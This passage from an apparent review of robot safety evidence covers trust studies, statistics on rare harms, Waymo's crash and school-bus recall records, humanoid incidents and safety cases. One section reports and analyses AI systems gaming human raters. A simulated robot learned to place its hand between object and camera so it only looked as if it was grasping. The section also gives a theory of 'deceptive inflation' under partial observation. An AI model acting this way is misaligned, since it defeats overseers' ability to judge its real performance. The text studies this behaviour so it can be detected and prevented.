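More recent experiments have studied what makes people follow a robot that is wrong. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search for hidden cubes with a robotic dog controlled by a hidden operator. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes. It also either followed the student and did a "happy dance" when they succeeded, or stayed away and ignored them. The student and dog then worked on nine picture puzzles, and the dog recommended a wrong answer to five of them.

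Students who had worked with the bad but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a good one, and gave it similar trust ratings. Only the dog that was both bad and inattentive lost students' trust. In interviews, 68% of students with the bad but attentive dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with the bad and inattentive one. The result for questionnaire trust ratings is statistically strong, but the result for following wrong answers is borderline and needs repeating.

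The finding applies directly to the cooking study described at the start, in which a robot arm turned its knife away from anyone who approached. If attentiveness also raises people's trust in unrelated abilities, they may assume that such an arm has a firm grip because it turns the blade away from them.

People can follow a robot's advice even when they suspect it is malfunctioning. In *Who Should I Believe?* by Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), 176 people watched a video in which a home healthcare robot told its user to take medication at 4 pm, though the user remembered 5 pm. Of those who picked one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's, including some who suspected a malfunction. In half of the videos, the robot explained where its information came from, which changed what people thought had caused the disagreement but had no significant effect on their decisions. The scenario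 never revealed who was right, so following the robot was not necessarily a mistake. But an observer who recorded only people's behaviour would miss that some of them suspected a fault.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people reversed their judgements of who was an enemy and who was a civilian when a robot randomly disagreed with them.

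Trust can recover even when the robot has not been repaired. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) found that after a robot guided people badly in a simulated office, a well-timed apology or promise to do better restored their trust. Adding an apology to the kitchen arm's software could therefore raise its approval rating without making the knife any less likely to fall.

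### Behaviour that looks right only to the camera

In the studies so far, people misjudged a robot that researchers had scripted. Training on human feedback can also create misleading behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which people compared pairs of short video clips and simulated robots learned from their choices. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

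This can happen without the robot intending to mislead anyone. The evaluators could not tell a real grasp from a hand that only looked in the image as if it were grasping the object, so they rewarded both, and the false grasp was presumably easier to learn. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

Another remedy is to add cameras. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested this with an automatic judge that sorted 180 recordings of real robots into successes, partial successes and failures. The judge was right 83.9% of the time with one view and 92.8% with several, so its errors fell by more than half, mainly because an object hidden from one camera was often visible to another. The test didn't include human raters, but they would probably benefit too. Extra cameras still wouldn't show how hard a gripper is squeezing.

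### What a partial view does to training

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of the problem. Raters see only part of each run, so they have to guess the rest. The theory assumes that they consider every run that would have looked the same, and average the values of those runs according to how likely each one seems:

apparent value = sum of (rater's probability for each possible run × true value of that run)

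Standard training treats this apparent value as the true one. Suppose the kitchen arm can hold a knife securely or loosely, and the two grips look identical on video. A secure handover is worth 10 points, and a loose one is worth 2 because the knife might drop. The secure grip takes a second longer, which subtracts 1 point. Raters assume that any normal-looking handover has a 90% chance of being secure, so before accounting for time they value either handover at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points.

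| Grip | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, one second slower | 9 | 8.2 |
| Loose | 2 | 9.2 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this 1-point gap means raters prefer the loose grip 73% of the time. Training on their choices would teach the arm to hold knives loosely.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the learned policy looks better to raters than the best policy does, and raters overestimate it more. Here the overestimate grows from zero to 7.2 points. A second fault, overjustification, occurs when a policy sacrifices real value to correct raters' doubts. An arm would do this if it held every knife up to the camera for five seconds to show its grip, because the blade would spend longer in the air near someone's hands. They prove that a learned policy must show at least one of these faults if it isn't truly the best but feedback ranks it above one that is.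 The proof assumes that the same run always looks the same to raters.

Unless some clips reveal the grip, no number of comparisons can distinguish raters who think a loose grip is a minor flaw from raters who think it is a disaster. Suppose the secure grip were worth 11 points before the time penalty and the loose grip −7. Raters would still arrive at 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−7) = 9.2 and make the same choices.

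One remedy may be to tell the training program what raters can see and what they assume about the rest. Lang and colleagues tested this on four toy problems about installing software, using a program in place of human raters. The method found the best policy in three of the problems, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Standard training found it in none. With real people, a developer would first have to find out what the raters assume, which may be harder than fitting a sensor.

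### A thousand approving viewers

Suppose 1,000 people watch the kitchen arm hand over a knife, and all of them approve. The developer wants to know whether the arm's grip is firm or slips once in 10,000 handovers, and initially thinks both are equally likely.

If everyone watched the same successful handover, their approval adds no evidence of a firm grip, because they would have approved of a weak one just as readily. If each person watched a different handover, the developer learns that 1,000 handovers went by without a slip. As with the 600-handover trial described at the start, this raises the probability of a firm grip only slightly, from 50% to about 52.5%. The increase comes from the number of handovers, which a counter on the gripper could have recorded without any viewers.

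Treating the approvals as independent evidence is dangerous. If a developer assumed that each viewer had a 55% chance of approving of a firm grip and a 50% chance of approving of a weak one, the combined approvals would seem to give odds of more than 10^41 to 1 in favour of a firm grip. That absurd confidence would come entirely from assuming that viewers can see a fault that none of them can see.

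A direct measurement would help far more. Suppose a force sensor in the gripper flags 90% of weak grips and 5% of firm ones. One reading without a flag would raise the probability of a firm grip from 50% to about 90%.

Developers also need to know which sensor can reveal which fault. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) designed a test of this for automatic detectors. He disturbed the surroundings of a simulated two-armed robot to produce failed runs that the robot logged as successes. He then compared detectors that received only the robot's joint readings with one that used vision, while the simulator hid the true outcome from all of them. A developer could do the same with human raters, showing some the video alone and others the video with a graph of grip force.

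### Judging by what the robot seems able to do

People also rely on their expectations of robots in general to judge what they can't see. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) reviews evidence that people quickly infer a robot's abilities from its looks and manner, that fictional robots raise their expectations of real ones, and that cute robot faces seem more trustworthy. It adds that researchers have measured these impressions almost entirely with a single questionnaire after a brief encounter.

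Overestimating a robot's abilities can be fatal. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its safety driver relied on it too much. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) reports that the official investigation cited overoptimistic assumptions about the car's abilities as a key factor.

Experience with a robot can correct people's expectations, though the measured effect is small. In *Safe Spot* (2024), people who had met a four-legged robot before rated its safety at 3.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for people who knew it only from the media. Some said its sudden, inconsistent movements had made them less confident. Yet the two groups kept about the same distance from it. Media can also make people more fearful. One respondent in *Robots in the City* worried about humanoids after watching a YouTube video of one thrashing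 about as it fell.

There is little evidence that people reject safe movements because they look strange. It is mostly remarks like these and the three correct actions that coffee drinkers mistook for errors. There is better evidence that people accept smooth movements that are wrong. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before and after the first video, people bet $2 of their payment on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. Their answers were combined into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

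| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw a stapler away | −0.67 |
| Threw a reusable thermos flask away | +0.19 |

People judged the robot far more harshly for clumsiness than for throwing away somebody's flask. The differences fell just short of the study's threshold for strong evidence, but the pattern should worry anyone who builds kitchen robots, because people may well mark a robot arm down for fumbling a ladle but forgive it for smoothly handing them a knife blade-first.

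Confidence also came back quickly. After two more videos, both showing successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least middling confidence. A robot with a one-in-three chance of failing each attempt would still succeed twice in a row 44% of the time.

In a street study, *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a robot had trouble recognising objects that people recognised easily. Only one interviewee lost trust in the robot, and some thought that admitting uncertainty made it seem more human.

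Trained raters may be more critical. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), people without experience of robot arms made mostly positive comments and described the tasks. People who worked with such arms commented on shaky movements, user safety and a moment when the arm accidentally touched a bottle. This is encouraging, but the study did not count how many faults each group missed.

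### Planting faults to test the raters

Researchers can count missed faults by planting faults among the recordings and checking who notices them. Violette and colleagues did this in effect, because they knew what the robot had done in every video. When the robot threw away the flask and left the bottle on the table, 42% of viewers said that it had successfully put the bottle in the bin. Only 26 people saw that video, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. Among the other 300 participants, at most eight disagreed with the researchers about whether the robot had succeeded. A low miss rate for one kind of fault therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate for another.

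Asking raters for written reasons, as Jangir and colleagues did, may make them more attentive but can't show them anything outside the picture.

For the kitchen arm, a developer could film 60 blade-first handovers to a dummy hand and mix them in with several thousand ordinary ones. If the raters catch all 60, their miss rate for that fault is probably below 5%. The planted handovers have to be as varied and brief as real ones, and few enough that raters don't come to expect them, or the measured miss rate will be too low.

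The developer should also deliberately include the fault that raters are unlikely to see, by filming some handovers with worn gripper pads and others with new ones. If the raters flag 5% of the handovers in both groups, they can't tell a weak grip from a firm one, and the developer can't use their approval as evidence about the grip.

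## Incidents, complaints and harm rates of deployed robots

A developer can plant only faults that someone has thought of. Other faults appear once a robot is in daily use, because it works far longer than in any trial and in places that nobody set up for it. It also meets people who never volunteered, such as a neighbour's toddler who walks up to a kitchen arm, has had no safety briefing and can't fill in a questionnaire. Most importantly, people are actually injured during deployment, and counting those injuries tests the low-harm claim directly, whatever people think of the robot, though a complete count is hard to get.

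### What reaches the record and what doesn't

Driverless cars probably have the most complete injury records of any robot that works among the public. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires their operators to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, as well as many minor bumps. Human drivers report much less. Waymo's Safety Impact page cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so comparing raw counts would make human drivers look safer than they are. In a kitchen, missing reports would instead make the robot look safer than it is, since someone with a small cut from the robot's arm will usually put on a plaster and tell nobody.

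NHTSA amended its reporting order in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so totals from before and after that date may not be comparable.

Near misses are more common than injuries, so they can reveal a hazard sooner. But because no one is hurt, a near miss such as a knife landing beside someone's foot is recorded only if a sensor detects it or a person reports it.

People complain only if they notice a problem, mind it and know whom to tell, so complaints over-represent visible faults and organised people. Complaints are still useful because people can describe a problem without having to fit it into the developer's list of known faults.

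Public video is the most selective record. People share a clip of a robot kicking someone, but not the hundreds of performances in which nothing happened. A clip can prove that a hazard exists but not how common it is, and it often doesn't show whether the robot was acting on its own or under remote control.

### The rule of three

Suppose the kitchen arm completes n handovers without hurting anyone. Its true injury rate could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. Let p be the chance of an injury in each handover. If the handovers are independent and p never changes, the chance of n harmless handovers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

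(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. With a few dozen trials or fewer, the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate.

| Handovers without an injury | 95% upper bound on the injury rate |
|---|---|
| 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 4,284 | 1 in about 1,400 (0.07%) |
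| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The second row matches the number of rollouts in Atreya and colleagues' trials. Even if all of those rollouts had been harmless, the true harm rate could still be 0.07% per rollout. At that rate per handover, a kitchen arm making 20 handovers a day would hurt someone about every ten weeks.

Showing that a robot arm causes fewer than one injury per million handovers takes about three million handovers without an injury. One arm would need more than 400 years to complete them, but arms in 1,000 homes could do it in five months. Evidence about rare harms therefore has to come mostly from deployment, so the first households take on the risk before anyone knows how large it is.

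The developer could still reach the target after a single injury, but would need 4.7 million handovers instead of three million, because the upper bound with one event in n trials is about 4.7/n.

### When the calculation breaks down

The rule assumes that p stays the same, but a software update can change it, so strictly the count restarts with each new version. If the developer updates the arms in those 1,000 homes every month, each version completes about 600,000 handovers, and even a clean record can't bring the bound below 1 in 200,000. The developer may have good reason to think that an update to the speech software didn't affect the grip, but that reason has to come from knowing how the software works, because the handover count can't support it.

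The trials also have to be independent. Suppose only ten arms carried out all three million handovers, and one arm in a hundred leaves the factory with a defective gripper. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten has the defect, so their clean record is weak evidence about the arms still in the warehouse. For factory defects the relevant n is 10, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of defective arms.

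The other common problem is that a robot's surroundings change. Waymo's robotaxis had driven millions of miles on dry city streets, which provided almost no evidence about how they would handle flooded lanes on faster roads or construction zones on freeways. In May 2026 the company recalled its software because a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it decided on another recall, over freeway construction zones. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and began to resume it on 25 June.

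### Driverless cars, where the exposure is large enough

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a good deal within a city. The rates below are per million miles and count crashes regardless of fault.

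| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row works out to about three crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% upper bound is only about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate, so chance can't explain the difference.

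For single cities the evidence is more mixed. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because none occurred in either. The rule of three shows that these two results are not equally strong:

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

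The upper bound is far below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, so Atlanta's record alone can't rule out that the cars are worse than human drivers there.

Waymo's advantage does not depend on the adjustment for unreported human crashes. That adjustment applies only to the "any reported injury" row, and removing it lowers the human rate to about 2.56, which would still leave Waymo's rate 74% lower. The other rows have no adjustment, which if anything favours the human drivers.

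Crash rate comparisons can also mislead when the rates use different units. Most crashes involving human drivers involve more than one vehicle, so the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes. Comparing that count with the national crash rate would make robotaxis look much worse than they are, and Waymo correctly uses crashed-vehicle rates instead.

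The comparison still has limits. Waymo does the analysis itself, although it uses publicly available crash reports and a method its researchers published in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' lower crash rate doesn't necessarily mean they are safer than a careful, sober driver. The benchmark also excludes freeways and isn't adjusted for the time of day. The top row omits a possible serious crash if Waymo can't obtain a police report in time.

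The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark (15 compared with 404), but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it (88 compared with 169).

These figures are still much better evidence of low harm than anything in the earlier sections. Unlike disengagement reports, they don't depend on how nervous a test driver is, but they leave out everything that ended without a crash.

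### How school buses exposed what the crash figures had missed

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at such a bus, then drove round the front of it and down its left side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no crashes or injuries. In it, NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and, given that mileage, judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

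Waymo later traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault.

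According to the recall report, Waymo's own monitoring also detected an incident on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November.

Outsiders then made their most valuable contribution by showing that the problem persisted. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing vehicles, and the school district wrote to Waymo that it had documented 19 illegal passings, including one while a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall. In early December the company announced a recall but declined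 to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin count had risen to 23 by late January 2026, and that the district said violations had continued after the recall. One passing on 12 January had a different immediate cause, which was incorrect human feedback. The car stopped correctly for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator.

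In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to find out what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a citation depends on someone recording the violation.

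Crash rates could not have revealed this behaviour, because none of the passings that led to the recall ended in a collision. That record is very weak evidence that the manoeuvre is safe to perform next to children. The recall report lists 12 citations, and for 12 passings without a collision, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the chance of a collision per passing.

A short trial would probably have missed the fault too. Blad quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Even if there were only 2,000 encounters a week, the 12 citations over seven weeks would amount to fewer than one per thousand encounters, although the true number of violations was probably higher.

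The records don't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers in this respect. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this, but the recall report doesn't give the figures.

The regulator learns of harm much faster when the reporting rules cover it. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), the company told the agency the same day and filed the required crash report five days later, so the case was counted without anyone outside the company having to film it.

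### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have no comparable crash record. What the public knows about their accidents in 2026 comes mainly from video:

| When | What happened | Known injury |
|---|---|---|
| March | A robot at a show in Shaanxi, China, hit a boy in the face as it spun round | Not reported |
| June (reported) | A robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration | Not reported |
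| September (reported) | A robot in China kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand | None |
| September (reported) | A robot in a Russian electronics shop made kicking movements at a customer who had pushed it | Not reported |
| October | A Unitree H2-X fell during a side flip in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg | Not reported |

Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes the first and last of these, and a sports day in Xinjiang where a robot fell during a martial arts display as children ran onto the field. Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) covers the kick in June and reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If it was, a log of malfunctions would not include the incident. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), a Romanian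 news report on the two September cases, warns that the Russian robot's movements could have come from its programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator.

Several of these clips show the same hazard: a robot performs a vigorous routine while people, often children, stand within reach of its arms and legs. An engineer can address this hazard by keeping the audience further back, even without knowing the harm rate.

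Manufacturers say they know of no case in which a humanoid seriously hurt or killed someone, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in mid-2026. Such injuries could still have happened without their knowledge. For example, some humanoids go to rental companies that supply them for shows, and the manufacturer may never hear if a performer breaks a wrist.

Even a true count of zero would be hard to interpret, because nobody has published how long these robots spend near people. The available figures only count machines. About 16,000 humanoids went into use in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's data.

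Suppose these 54,000 robots have caused no serious injury at all. The rule of three then gives very different answers depending on how many hours each has spent within reach of a person:

| Hours near people per robot | Total hours | Upper bound on serious injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 540,000 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5,400,000 | 0.56 |

A household robot might spend 1,000 hours a year near its owners. At that level of use, up to one home in 180 could have a serious injury each year on the first row's figure, or up to one in 1,800 on the second. The clean record is compatible with either rate, and both would be alarming for a product that companies hope to sell by the million.

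The operating hours so far also come from settings unlike a home. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Some of those in factories work behind a barrier, such as Agility's robots at one car-parts plant, which operate inside a Plexiglas cage. Hours spent performing rehearsed dances or working in a cage provide little evidence about whether a robot can safely carry a pan past a toddler.

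Some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and a safety engineer quoted in Mint warns that one that loses power can fall over and crush someone. Even the emergency stop can therefore be a hazard, because cutting power to a robot that has to balance can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. Neura Robotics says its 176-pound model will first try to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapse onto itself. An ISO expert panel is working on a stability standard but doesn't expect to publish it until mid-2028.

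## Combining human evidence with other evidence in a safety case

Few developers can count injuries over millions of hours of operation before they sell their first robot. Until they have that data, they have to argue from a mixture of weaker evidence, and they use a safety case to set out how they combine it.

### From claim to evidence

A safety case for the kitchen arm might start with the claim that the arm is safe enough to hand tools to adults in a home kitchen. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. As *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the main claim goes at the top, and a stated strategy splits it into smaller claims, for example by dealing with each hazard in turn. The splitting stops when a claim is small enough for a test result to support directly.

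The tree also records the assumptions behind each claim and the context in which it holds. If the stated context is limited to five listed knives and a household of adults, the case does not support using the arm around a toddler.

A safety case's tree of claims and evidence can look complete and still contain a bad argument. For example, a developer could cite the approval of 1,000 viewers as evidence that a robot's grip rarely slips, although viewers can't see a weak grip. Paterson and colleagues provide templates for common arguments, with blanks for the details of each system, but warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

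### The six stages of AMLAS

Their method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). A team works through six stages while it develops the system, and each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, such as software that recognises road signs. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation for policies that learn by trial and error.

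The last column of the table applies the stages to the kitchen arm.

| Stage | What the team does | Where human judgement could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the system and its surroundings, and decides which safety requirements the policy must meet | Cooks, carers and engineers look for hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into requirements that engineers can train and test for | People check the requirements against recorded handovers |
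| 3. Data | Plans the training and the tests | Raters label handovers under agreed rules |
| 4. Learning | Trains the policy and runs internal tests | Preference judgements shape the policy |
| 5. Verification | Tests the finished policy on new cases | New raters look for faults, including planted ones |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the policy inside the whole robot and logs its errors | Owners report problems, and reviewers watch recordings |

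The team can go back a stage whenever a result makes that necessary. For example, if verification shows that the arm mishandles wet knives, the team may need a new requirement and more training with wet handles.

### Finding hazards and checking the requirements

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. Their scoping stage includes a HAZOP, a structured study in which specialists ask what would happen if each part of a system did too much, too little or the opposite of what was intended. Through it, the researchers found that a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones would put the cargo at substantial risk. They also considered the danger to staff who would have to retrieve a damaged vehicle, which no recording of the vehicle's driving would show.

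People who know the setting can do the same for the kitchen arm. An occupational therapist might point out that someone with a tremor takes longer to close their hand round a handle, so the arm must not let go too early.

Turning hazards into unambiguous requirements is difficult. One requirement is that the vehicle must not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps. An engineer could read this as a limit on each visit, and then accept a vehicle that spends 15 steps in each of four zones, or 60 in total. The collision requirement presumably allows a collision in at most 10% of missions, but its wording could mean that the vehicle need only avoid a collision 10% of the time. Imrie and colleagues considered the requirements clear enough to give to the engineers unchanged.

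Human judgement can catch such mistakes before training starts. Suppose the kitchen arm's requirement is that the blade must point away from the hand when the arm lets go. The developer could show people 200 recorded handovers and compare their judgements with whether each handover met the requirement. People might object to handovers that met it, such as one where the arm swings the blade past someone's face and turns it round at the last moment. Their objections would show that the requirement has to cover the whole movement. Imrie and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning in general, where it is hard to judge whether a single action is safe without looking at the actions before and after it.

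### A compact case for the kitchen arm

Suppose the developer wants at most one injury per million knife handovers. Considering only the arm's two known faults, the injury rate is:

blade-first rate × chance that the person reaches anyway × chance of a cut + slip rate × chance that the knife hits someone

The arm originally offered the blade first once in every 100 handovers, and people reached for it anyway in one of every 100 such cases. The grip slipped once in every 10,000 handovers. If half of the people who reach for a blade cut themselves and one in 20 falling knives hits someone, offering the blade first causes 50 injuries per million handovers and slipping causes 5. To reach the target, the developer could reduce blade-first handovers to 1 in 10,000 and slips to 1 in 100,000. Each fault would then cause half an injury per million handovers.

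The table sets out a case built on these targets.

| Claim | Human evidence that helps | Engineering evidence still needed | Observation that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade orientation is acceptable (blade first at most once in 10,000 handovers) | Labels from new raters, to check the camera system that measures blade angle; trials of how often people reach anyway | About 32,000 handovers without a blade-first one, if the camera system misses up to 5% | Repeated blade-first handovers with one type of knife, or people reaching anyway more than once in 100 |
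| Contact force is tolerable (empty gripper only) | Pain thresholds for the hand and arm | Force measurements on a dummy hand at full speed; proof that the arm keeps a held blade away from people | A force above the limit, or a bruise from a force below it |
| Users are not alarmed | Questionnaires, and the approach speed at which people say "stop" | Logs showing that arms in homes move as the tested arm did | One group of users, such as older people, regularly stepping back |
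| The grip rarely slips (at most once in 100,000 handovers) | Reports of dropped tools, but not approval ratings | 300,000 grips without a slip, with worn pads and wet handles included | Two slips in the first 10,000 handovers in homes |
| Errors are noticed in use | Complaints and recorded reactions | A slip sensor in every gripper, with its own log | A random check that finds errors missing from both the complaints and the log |

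The rule of three gives the test sizes. The grip test needs no volunteers, and 100 grippers could finish it in about eight hours at one grip every ten seconds each. Using 100 grippers also makes a factory defect more likely to show up. Two slips in the first 10,000 home handovers would defeat the grip claim, because an arm that met the target would have less than a 0.5% chance of slipping that often.

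One of the numbers in the calculation, the 1 in 100 chance that someone reaches for a blade, depends on human behaviour. The developer can estimate this chance with a blunt replica knife, but it may change over time. If owners get used to the arm and start reaching for 1 blade in 10, blade-first handovers will cause 5 injuries per million instead of 0.5, even though the arm hasn't changed. The developer would have to repeat the measurement with people who have owned the arm for months.

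It may be easier to change the design than to collect all this evidence. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where possible, then add protection, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. If the arm handed over knives in a sheath, both faults would be far less dangerous. The developer would still have to show that the sheath stays on and that owners don't throw it away.

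### Evidence that counts only once

Developers often use people's judgements to train a policy and then ask the same people whether the result is good. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a robot arm has a hard-to-see fault, such as a blade that a person's hand hides from the camera. Suppose also that a panel of raters would approve of a sound arm 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time.

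| Approval from | Probability that the arm doesn't have the fault |
|---|---|
| One panel that had no part in the training | 83% |
| That panel and another one with a different camera | 96% |
| The same panel, asked again about the same videos | 83% |
| One panel whose answers trained the arm | 50% |

Asking the same people again adds almost nothing, because they will almost certainly repeat their answer. If those people also trained the arm, even their first approval is weak evidence. Training pushes the arm towards whatever the panel approves of, so any remaining fault is probably one the panel overlooks. The panel would then approve of a faulty arm about as often as a sound one. Training may well have made the fault less likely, but the panel's approval isn't evidence that it did.

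New videos don't solve this if the raters and the camera angle stay the same. The drone study described earlier had this limitation because one person labelled the flights used to build and test the warning system.

AMLAS-RL reduces the problem by giving verification to an independent team, which writes a test plan that the developers can't see while they build the system. This stops them from tuning the policy to the test. But the independent team could still use the same raters or camera angles as the developers, so it should choose different ones.

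Retesting a policy until it passes also weakens the evidence. Suppose a faulty policy has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers make minor changes that don't fix the fault and submit the policy ten times, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The safety case should therefore report the failed attempts as well as the pass.

Training feedback remains useful for finding hazards. If a rater wrote during training that the blade came close to someone's face, that comment identifies a real problem no matter how often the developer uses it. But it can't show how common the problem is in the finished arm.

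### When users, bystanders and experts disagree

Whose judgement should count depends on the claim. An owner is the best authority on whether the arm frightens them, and an engineer can't overrule them by citing a force measurement. But the owner's confidence in the grip shouldn't outweigh a failed gripper test. Owners may accept some risk to themselves, but they can't accept it on behalf of a visiting child.

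A majority vote is often the wrong rule for visible hazards. In a medical example from Imrie and colleagues, at least three experts check each image of a skin lesion and label it cancerous if in doubt. The same approach would suit blade-first handovers. Suppose each of three raters misses 20% of unsafe handovers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for calling a handover unsafe | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
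|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 20% | 5% |
| At least two of the three flag it | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.8% | 14.3% |

The last rule misses very little but raises many false alarms, which an expert can then check more closely. The 0.8% is optimistic, though, because a blade hidden from one rater is usually hidden from all three.

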